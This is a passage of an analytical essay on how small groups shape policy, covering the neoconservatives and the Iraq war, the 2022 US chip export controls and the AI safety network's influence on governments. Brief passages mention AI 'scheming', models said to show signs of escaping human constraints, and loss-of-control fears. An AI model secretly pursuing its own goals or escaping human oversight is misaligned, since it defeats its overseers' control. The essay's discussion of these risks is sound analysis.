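He finds all four in the administration's case. For example, officials cited Saddam's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

In a democracy, open debate is supposed to expose such claims. The **marketplace of ideas** theory holds that voters have good reason to examine the arguments for war because they bear its burdens. Kaufmann thinks the marketplace failed in 2002 and 2003 for five reasons. The administration changed the question under debate and controlled which intelligence the public saw. Presidents have more authority than their critics on national security. The press, independent experts and the opposition were too weak to correct the administration, and the September 11 attacks had frightened people.

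Changing the question can create a majority for war. Before 2002, officials mostly discussed whether Saddam could be kept from attacking his neighbours, and most experts thought he could be. The administration asked instead whether he might attack the United States. Suppose that 30 of 100 politicians want to invade Iraq to protect its neighbours, while 70 prefer containment. If 40 of those 70 would accept a war to prevent an attack on America, support for invasion rises to 70, although nobody has changed their mind about whether protecting Iraq's neighbours justifies a war. Kaufmann takes this idea from the political scientist William Riker, who studied how politicians win by introducing new issues.

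The administration's control of intelligence made the new question more alarming. Shortly before Congress voted in October 2002, the administration released part of an official estimate of Iraq's weapons but kept secret 40 caveats and dissents. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were not for nuclear use. The tubes were a central part of the nuclear claim. That month 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorise force, although most House Democrats voted against it.

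Kaufmann mostly blames the White House as a whole, but some of his evidence points to the neoconservatives. In 2001 and 2002, Wolfowitz repeatedly pressed the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to endorse a book claiming that Saddam was behind the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Both agencies had already examined the book and found it worthless. By the time of the invasion, the supposed link between Saddam and al-Qaeda was part of the public case for war. Specialists rejected this idea and a member of the group kept promoting it, which is good evidence that the group influenced how the war was framed, although Cheney and others promoted it too.

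Polls suggest that the campaign had some effect. Support for an invasion fell from 74 percent in November 2001 to about 50 percent in August 2002, when the campaign began, and rose to 66 percent by March 2003. Harvey attributes the rise to Bush's decision to work through the United Nations. The polls can't separate the two effects, because the campaign and the turn to the United Nations began within weeks of each other. Support for invading without UN approval or allies rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 45 percent in late August, before Bush went to the United Nations. That counts against Harvey's explanation, but most of the campaign also came after that increase.

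In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Ronald Krebs and Kaufmann disagree about why the opposition failed. Krebs puts more weight on the September 2001 attacks than on the powers of the presidency. He argues that after the attacks, Americans judged dangers more by what was possible than by what was probable. Democrats who doubted the administration's claims could say that an Iraqi attack was unlikely but not that it was impossible, so many kept quiet.

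If Krebs is right, a different administration could have won support for a war almost as easily, and the skill of this war's advocates mattered less. But the attacks did not make Americans think of Iraq specifically, and Krebs himself says that the administration exploited them to advance a policy it already favoured. In *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), the political scientist Daniel Nexon also saw a risk of circular reasoning. The opposition's failure does not show that it was bound to fail, since better organisation or different arguments might have worked. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear accounts for the failure.

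### Britain and the two schools

Britain went to war without American neoconservatives in its government. Patrick Porter's book on the British decision (2019), which Stieb summarises, draws on documents that an official inquiry released in 2016. Porter finds that Tony Blair's government was as committed as Bush's to Western military dominance and the spread of liberal democracy, never seriously considered alternatives to war, and worried mainly about making the war look legitimate. On 11 October 2001, Blair wrote to Bush that he had "no doubt" they had to deal with Saddam.

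This suggests that many people outside the neoconservative group shared its ideas about power and democracy. It is weaker evidence about who started the war, because Britain was responding to American plans and was very unlikely to invade Iraq alone. The French and German governments agreed that Iraq had broken its obligations to the United Nations but opposed the invasion, so alarm about Iraq's weapons was not enough to make a government choose war.

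Stieb divides scholars of the war into two schools. The security school, which includes Leffler, holds that Bush invaded mainly because the September 11 attacks made him unwilling to tolerate a hostile state that might arm terrorists. The hegemony school, which includes Walt and Porter, holds that the main purpose was to preserve or extend American dominance, and that Iraq's weapons were largely a pretext. Harvey is close to the security school, since he thinks the attacks and American power would have pushed any president towards war. Ahmad and Flibbert are closer to the hegemony school. But that school is divided, and Butt thinks the neoconservatives played only a superficial part in a war about power.

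Both schools have trouble with their sources. In War on the Rocks, Stieb criticises Leffler for following the officials he interviewed in playing down ideology. Those officials would rather be remembered as cautious than zealous. But Harvey points out that blaming the neoconservatives is convenient too, because it lets Democrats who voted for the war say they were deceived and Republicans say their party was hijacked.

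Stieb suggests that each school may answer a different question. The security school explains why the war came after the 2001 attacks, since almost nobody thinks the United States would have invaded without them. The hegemony school explains why the target was Iraq, when Iran supported more terrorism and North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme. The neoconservatives matter most to the second question, because they had named Iraq years before the attacks and helped make war there seem a natural response. But many others had also named Iraq by 1998, so Harvey's doubts that the neoconservatives were necessary carry weight.

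### Influence that a Gore war would not rule out

A war under Gore might have come later. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reported that Iraq was now cooperating actively and that inspectors could finish disarming it in months. Bush invaded less than two weeks later. A president who waited until the autumn might have learned that the weapons did not exist. So even if every likely president would have sent troops to the Gulf, the officials who had always distrusted inspections, many of them neoconservatives, may have affected the outcome by shortening the time Bush gave the inspectors.

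Gore would also have had less reason to link Saddam to al-Qaeda. Harvey himself says that few members of Congress believed in the link and that Gore would not have needed it to win support for inspections. The link is one of the clearest differences between Bush's case for war and the one Harvey imagines Gore making.

Planning for the occupation would probably have differed most. Rice later explained that the administration expected to defeat the Iraqi army and replace the leaders while ministries and police forces kept working. Rumsfeld was furious when the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation would need several hundred thousand troops. But Saunders attributes the lack of preparation mainly to Bush's dislike of nation building, which Rumsfeld and Rice shared. Bush started the war the neoconservatives wanted but made few plans for the democracy they hoped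 to build in Iraq.

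## Reconstruction from interviews: the 2022 chip export controls

The American government's internal papers on the chip export controls of October 2022 are still secret, so the fullest account, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), relies on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. The officials describe how a few scholars who had argued for such controls at a Washington think tank joined the White House staff and turned their ideas into regulations.

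### What the rules did

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the rules on 7 October 2022. One part required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse to grant one.

The other part covered chipmaking equipment. The Bureau set measurable limits in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). For logic chips, which do calculations, the limit was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). Officials would presume against a licence for any Chinese-owned factory in China that made chips at or beyond that generation.

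The rules also applied outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the American government claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, including advanced chips from Taiwan's TSMC, which uses American equipment.

Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had announced a new aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to think it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Under the new aim, a chip no longer became safe to sell to China as it aged. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau at the time, says in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that a control is useful until China can make something as good itself.

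### Computing power as a bottleneck

Chips had mostly been a trade issue. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, treated them that way in an October 2020 policy platform and warned that separating the American and Chinese economies would greatly harm the industry and its workers (SIA 2020).

Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tied chips to AI instead in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). He started from the cost of training a leading AI system, which could be tens of millions of dollars on specialised chips and many times more on ordinary ones. Few factories can make the specialised chips, and they depend on machines from a few companies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and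 three American firms had about 42 percent. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, which cost more than $100 million each. Khan concluded that without foreign equipment, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre generation, when the world's best were about to start making 5-nanometre chips.

Computing power was therefore easier to control than the other things AI needs. People can send data and algorithms across a border in seconds, whereas chips are physical objects whose speed engineers can measure and regulators can specify. A few governments can also stop sales of the equipment when only a few companies sell it.

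The rest of the reframing connected AI to military rivalry. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau says China uses advanced computing for military planning, autonomous systems, nuclear weapons design and surveillance of its citizens. Estevez, a former Pentagon official, compares having the best chips to having better radar.

Sullivan's speech broadened the idea of national security. Kevin Wolf, who had run export policy at the Commerce Department and later joined CSET, explains the change in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Export controls had traditionally covered items with an identifiable use in weapons, whereas the speech covered technologies that make a country stronger in many fields at once.

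Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, told The Wire China that its commercial sales were no more dangerous than sales of airliners or pickup trucks. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the controls are about economic competition, because the Chinese army will use AI whether or not civilians can buy American chips. He has a point, since an army probably needs far fewer chips than a whole country's internet companies. But the Bureau argues in the rule that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, which makes it harder for exporters to tell where a product will end up.

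### From the think tank to the White House

Jason Matheny led CSET, which opened in 2019 with money from a philanthropic foundation. His colleagues included Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) proposed export controls on equipment in response to China's subsidies for its chip factories. In September 2020, Matheny urged Congress to support such controls, in testimony that appears in CSET's *Preparing the U.S. Economy for an AI Future Through Wise Policy Choices*.

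Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and American security. In March 2021 the commission proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny by default licences to sell advanced chipmaking tools to China. Gregory Allen, an analyst at another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the question. Because Matheny belonged to both, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be.

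In 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and Chris McGuire, who had led research for the commission, joined the National Security Council staff and the White House science office. According to The Wire China, they were told as early as the presidential transition to work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Sullivan backed them. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

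President Biden approved the controls by early 2022. He had told his staff to "use a scalpel" on them but to "go for the jugular" in competing with China generally. These instructions were different enough to leave the staff considerable room to decide how far to go.

Events that summer affected the timing. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, firing missiles into the sea around the island. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China its two best AI chips. A former official said that the exercises made the need for speed clearer but that the controls were not a response to them. This fits Kingdon's theory, since the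 remedy was ready before the policy window opened.

### What the rule took from the papers

The most detailed version of the plan is Khan's (2021) policy brief *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published the month Biden took office. Its advice differed from the eventual rule in some important ways.

| Subject | Khan's advice in January 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Presume against licences for the most advanced | Much the same, for Chinese-owned factories above the limits |
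| Advanced chips for civilian use | Permit broadly, but deny them to the Chinese state, its military and human-rights violators | Presume against licences for the most powerful AI chips, whoever the buyer is |
| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly, if allies won't cooperate | Used the rule for AI chips and supercomputers |
| Allies | Act together if possible | Acted alone; Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023 |
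| Renting chips through the cloud | Vet large purchases | Left open |

The rule's controls on tools closely resemble Khan's proposals, including the presumption of denial. The rule was milder in one respect, since Khan wanted to restrict printing machines for chip generations as old as 45 nanometres. Khan had suggested a limit of about 16 nanometres as a concession if China dropped its subsidies.

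On the chips themselves, the rule went against Khan's advice. He had warned that a broad ban could "severely and irreparably harm" American chipmakers. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year China was giving its own industry. He wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips, which gives the United States leverage only while somebody is selling them. He did single out AI chips, but only for monitoring at first, with narrow controls if buyers misused them. By 2025 he was defending a much stricter policy, and told The Wire China that selling China unlimited numbers of a slowed-down version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

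The aim of keeping the largest possible lead was also new. The commission had recommended making it official policy to keep China two generations behind, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. Sullivan abandoned that standard 18 months later. Members of the group may have changed their minds in office, or Sullivan or someone else may have wanted to go further than they did. The group's papers are therefore good evidence that the government adopted its ideas on tool controls, but not that it did so on the chip ban.

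### Huawei, subsidies and the turn against China

Much of the policy had precedents under President Trump. In 2019 his administration barred the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. The ban did little at first, because companies argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China ASML's most advanced machines. Estevez sees "a continuity of action" between the first Trump administration and Biden's.

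The group was not clearly the first to think of withholding printing machines. Khan's 2019 paper cites the Huawei restrictions as a model, and McGuire told The Wire China that Trump had shown the United States had the legal tools. The group's contribution was to replace bans on named companies, which can buy through other companies, with technical thresholds that apply to every buyer in the country. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) contrasts Trump's restrictions on specific firms with Biden's dramatic expansion.

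Complaints about Chinese subsidies explain less. They could justify withholding chipmaking tools, because the subsidies were paying for factories that would compete with American ones, but they can't explain a ban on selling finished AI chips, which costs American firms sales and leaves their Chinese rivals more customers. The American industry asked for public investment and for measures agreed with allies, and it opposed unilateral restrictions. Congress approved $52 billion for the industry in August 2022, and the government imposed unilateral restrictions two months later.

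Equipment makers still influenced the details. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that the companies cooperated enough to convince officials that targeted rules would work, and went on doing "a ton of business in China". Nvidia wanted no limit, and a former Commerce official thought it might have got a more favorable limit by asking for less.

The bipartisan turn against China made some restrictions likely no matter who worked in the White House, but it doesn't explain why chips were treated so severely. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as vital technologies. A year later, the editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk observed that the administration had produced no comparable controls outside chips. Both parties distrusted China just as much in the other fields, but there was a detailed plan for chips, and people who had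 helped write it were in office. The chip supply chain was also unusually concentrated, which would have attracted officials even without the group. A similar ban wasn't possible in clean energy because China is itself a leading producer of the equipment.

A dispute in 2023 gives some evidence of what the Commerce Department would have done alone. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by designing two chips, the A800 and H800, that fell just within its limits. When officials revised the limits, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one person who spoke to The Wire China. The White House and the three other departments refused. Without a determined White House, the controls would probably still have existed but been looser. This is evidence about the White House as a whole, not about Chhabra or Khan in particular, since Sullivan could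 have insisted on strictness without them.

### What the interviews leave open

The interviews are most useful for the order of events. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021 Sullivan asked why, if the administration was planning chip controls on China, it wouldn't do the same to Russia. If they are right, the plan for China came first. A historian using only public documents might conclude that the war in Ukraine inspired the chip controls, because Sullivan's speech cited the technology restrictions on Russia as proof that such measures work.

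Former officials also had reasons to remember their work as deliberate. When The Wire China published its account in September 2025, Trump was loosening the controls and their designers were defending them in public. Saying that the policy was well under way before Pelosi's visit makes it sound less like a hurried reaction. Many of the interviewees were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether "several former officials" worked in different departments or shared an office with Chhabra.

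The most serious gap concerns the decision to ban AI chips as well as tools. The Wire China calls this "a critical extension of the plan" but doesn't report who proposed it or who objected. Drafts and memoranda from 2021 would probably show both, and they would do more than further interviews to establish what difference the group made.

Stories about small teams can also spread without any evidence. Two months after the rule, Eric Slesinger, a former government employee, described the people behind it as a fast, publicity-shy team in the White House, driven by "zealots who know how to work the system". In *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, he admitted that he had no inside knowledge and was guessing from the speed and coordination of the result. His guess was partly right, but it does not corroborate the later interviews.

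### After the specialists left

The Biden administration kept tightening the rules until it left office. Its last major measure, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, limited exports of AI chips to much of the world. In May, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called for its repeal, and five days later the Commerce Department said it had rescinded the rule. Estevez says the department only stopped enforcing it.

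Trump also broke up the offices that had run the policy. In April 2025 he fired David Feith, whom he had recently put in charge of technology at the National Security Council, and his administration later closed Feith's directorate. The Bureau lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff. The Wire China quotes a former official who compared this to building a nonproliferation regime without physicists.

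Meanwhile Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began dealing with Trump directly. The administration had banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China under Biden. In August 2025 it reversed the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought sounded like Nvidia's private talking points.

A larger change followed in December, when Trump agreed, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms the Bureau adopted in January 2026. Officials would judge applications case by case, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips would carry a 25 percent tariff. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind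 Nvidia's best chip, so the United States had roughly returned to the standard for chips that Sullivan had rejected.

The timing suggests that the specialists had been keeping the controls in place, since Congress was no friendlier to China than before. But a new president had also taken office, and he removed the specialists himself. A president who wanted a trade deal might have overruled them if they had stayed.

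Other parts of the policy survived without them. The restrictions on chipmaking tools remain, and Nvidia is still barred from selling China its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. China has also restricted imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

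Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November Huang lost his job after a personal scandal, and on 17 November his interim successor said the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes Huang as the loudest advocate of selling to China and attributes US approval of H200 sales partly to his relationship with Trump. If that is right, Nvidia's influence on the policy also depended heavily on one person's access.

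On 16 November the Bureau issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres abroad. The administration was divided over chip sales at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), and Trump was about to meet Xi again. Khan had described this loophole in January 2021 and proposed vetting large cloud purchases. Officials could easily have noticed it without him, because Chinese companies were openly renting such chips. But they would have had little reason to close it unless they too regarded computing power as the bottleneck.

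## Ethnography and insider testimony: the AI safety network and governments

CSET, the think tank where several designers of the chip controls had worked, opened with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation has also funded much of a larger network of people who believe that AI could cause a global catastrophe, some of whom work in governments or advise them. Outsiders have studied this network, and its members have written about themselves. These accounts are good evidence of how the network recruits people and whom it reaches, but weaker evidence of what governments would have done without it.

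### How the belief spreads

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, who had studied technology policy in China, began a study of the network with four colleagues at Princeton. They published it in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe.

Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long been meeting members of this close-knit community at AI events and became interested when it suddenly acquired a lot of money. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. His Future Fund made grants for work on AI and other long-term dangers. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but the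 community kept growing.

The researchers first examined the people the fund had paid, then four activities that hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Career advice reaches people before they have a view on AI. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes 80,000 Hours, a careers site that ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Its job board has listed positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as ways to reduce the danger from AI.

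Such a ranking can favour work on rare catastrophes. Suppose a charity can save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people. The grant saves 8,000 lives on average, so it ranks first. If the chance is one in ten million, the average falls to 800 and the charity ranks first. Nobody can measure the true chance, so a student has to rely largely on people who already work on the problem.

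Many of those people write on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. (Alignment means making AI systems act according to human values.) Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that a writer must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that a job in alignment research isn't enough. Newcomers therefore learn which arguments members respect before they can fully take part.

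Forecasting attaches dates and percentages to an event that has never happened, which makes the event easier to discuss alongside ordinary risks. Forecasts also create urgency, since a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to spend months on peer review. The practice has reached the US Senate. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his 2023 AI forums asking participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe.

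Researchers in the community often post papers on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on them. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. The sample included no papers from other parts of AI, where such checks may be just as rare.

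Prizes bring in people who might never read the forums. The Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about the future of AI (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). After FTX collapsed, Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, wrote that it would probably never pay. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy's own contest received 135 entries. Both funders asked for arguments that could change their minds, so the contests did not simply reward agreement. But entrants spent their time on the funder's question, and some probably kept working on it.

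Ahmed and colleagues attribute the community's reach mainly to its members taking jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. These members keep reading and writing for the same forums. Ahmed adds that the community has its own foundations, think tanks and polling groups, and uses them much as other interest groups use theirs. An official may hear the same warning from a professor, an engineer and a pollster who all learned it in the same place, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arises with Matheny, who belonged to both CSET and the commission on AI.

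The study calls the network an "epistemic community", but in a looser sense than Haas's. Ahmed and colleagues require shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, while Haas also required recognised expertise and a common policy aim. Some of the network's members have that expertise, but they disagree about policy. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes a cluster that wants to pause or stop AI development, including the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, from one that works on practical safety techniques, including Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. The first cluster may see a law as a failure even if the second welcomes it.

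### Criticism of the study and of the network

Ahmed's study has some of the weaknesses it criticises. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the authors had reviewed one another's papers. The issue collected work that had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of the papers were too negative about computer scientists or generalised too much about them. The editors took this as a sign that the field doesn't like to discuss power. They may be right, but peer review is a weak check when the reviewers share a grievance with the people they review.

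Ahmed is also sceptical of the danger. *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast summary, gives her view that the field depends on a sense of urgency it keeps recreating. In 2024 she argued that instructions for making biological weapons had been online since the internet began, so fears about AI's help were misplaced. Recent models' results on virology questions have undermined that argument. Her description of the community holds up better, because beliefs can spread through a job board just as easily whether they are true or false.

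People closer to the field have since made similar criticisms. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes funders, researchers and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work and live together and sometimes marry one another. It quotes researchers who compare studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, to ape language research from 50 years ago. The ape researchers wanted to find language and overinterpreted what they saw. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which now has a different name.

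A reader who agreed with Ford, the article's author, added that the field also communicates poorly with outsiders, relying on raw technical papers and abstract appeals about billions of future lives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

aog defends close-knit groups on the grounds that new ideas need them. Members can develop a thought that would sound absurd to outsiders until it is strong enough to defend. This is plausible for research, where somebody can eventually test the idea. It is a weaker defence of advice to governments, which may have to act before anybody has tested it.

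*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses the links among more than 6,000 papers and finds that AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, both work mostly within their own camps. If officials hear from only one camp, that may be more because of its money and contacts than because it is unusually reluctant to talk to the other.

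### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where they worked. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

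A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such staff. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded. Metcalf told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, though he gave no source. For comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

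Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of advanced AI, according to Transformer. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, written by a staff member, describes the team's job as increasing the number of talented people who try to prevent global catastrophes. The team has supported 80,000 Hours, university groups and training programmes such as MATS, whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Horizon still places people in government, but spending on its fellows is small compared with spending on research and training.

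Critics of the fellowships in Politico's reporting feared that attention to extinction would divert Congress from harms that AI was already causing. Horizon answered that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, but people who worry about AI are more likely to apply. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines can't show whether Congress was diverted, because they tested citizens, not committees. A better test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't, though senators who accept an AI fellow are probably already more interested in AI.

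The other charge was that the rules the network favoured would protect the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the White House, said that limits on who may build risky AI would give today's leading companies an advantage. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so help start-ups.

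Levine's argument holds if the law exempts small companies, and otherwise Venkatasubramanian's does. If compliance costs $5 million, it takes 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Open Philanthropy's ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic also created a conflict of interest that needed explaining.

The fellows' effect on the licensing plan is doubtful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, so the senator did not need a fellow to suggest it. Congress had not passed the plan by early 2025, when the American government turned against such rules.

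### One warning in several governments

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, repeated the comparison with nuclear war and said, "We must take those warnings seriously." Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general. Experts disagreed about whether advanced AI would be dangerous and even about whether it would transform society.

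In this case we know who brought the idea to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, because he said whom he was responding to. But his response was a speech and a set of proposals, and he has no power to regulate companies.

Britain did more. In April 2023, a month before the statement, its government announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million to help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, a goal as much about industry as about danger. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had publicly warned against a race to build "God-like AI", to chair it. The taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, report that the institute employed dozens of researchers,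 including some of the leading specialists in AI safety.

Britain also held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park that November. The countries present, including China, agreed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The safety community had popularised the specialist term "alignment", so the phrase is good evidence that officials had taken up the community's ideas. The taskforce's early date suggests Britain would have spent money on advanced AI anyway. The community's influence shows more clearly between April and November, as the aim moved from building AI towards testing it.

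Other governments copied the institute. The United States announced one at the same time as Britain, with $10 million and about a dozen staff, and Japan followed in February 2024. Paul Christiano, the American institute's head of safety, had worked at OpenAI and founded the research group from which METR grew. According to Transformer, he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Critics can fairly call that a conflict of interest, but such ties are also to be expected when a government hires specialists from a field that was tiny a few years earlier.

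Governments then put less emphasis on the warning. By July 2024 France, the host of the summit after Seoul, had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and given more weight to innovation. At the summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. That month Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

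Donald Trump's return to office explains much, but not all, of this, because France had changed the summit's name months before he won the election. Between 2023 and 2025, the people in office changed, as did how much governments wanted AI companies of their own, but the network was no smaller or poorer. Its influence lasted longer in organisations than in speeches because the institutes survived under new names.

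Officials' interest in the danger revived in 2026. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, wrote that year that two events had alerted more people than any open letter: the appearance of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and a dispute involving the US Department of War. He thought officials had changed their minds about cyberattacks but not yet about biological weapons or loss of control. In June President Trump signed the order that asked companies for early access to new models, and in July the UN held a two-day dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. This looks like what Kingdon called a focusing event, with the network's proposals ready beforehand.

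In November 2026 the warning appeared in Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, though how it got there is unknown. According to the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

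The idea could have reached Qiushi through Chinese scientists, several of whom signed the 2023 statement, or through the diplomats who had worked on the Bletchley declaration. Or the writers may have drawn their own conclusions from the behaviour of recent models, which the essay cites as a reason for concern. They may also have had a political motive, since the essay is about global governance and a serious danger strengthens the case for giving China a larger part in writing the rules. Without drafts or testimony from the journal, an outsider can't tell these explanations apart, and the essay's resemblance to the 2023 statement shows at most that the two share an idea.

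### Private briefings and public campaigns

The CeSIA co-founder wrote that about 70 percent of his organisation's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. He thought the AI safety community puts too much effort into research and public campaigns and too little into such memos and letters.

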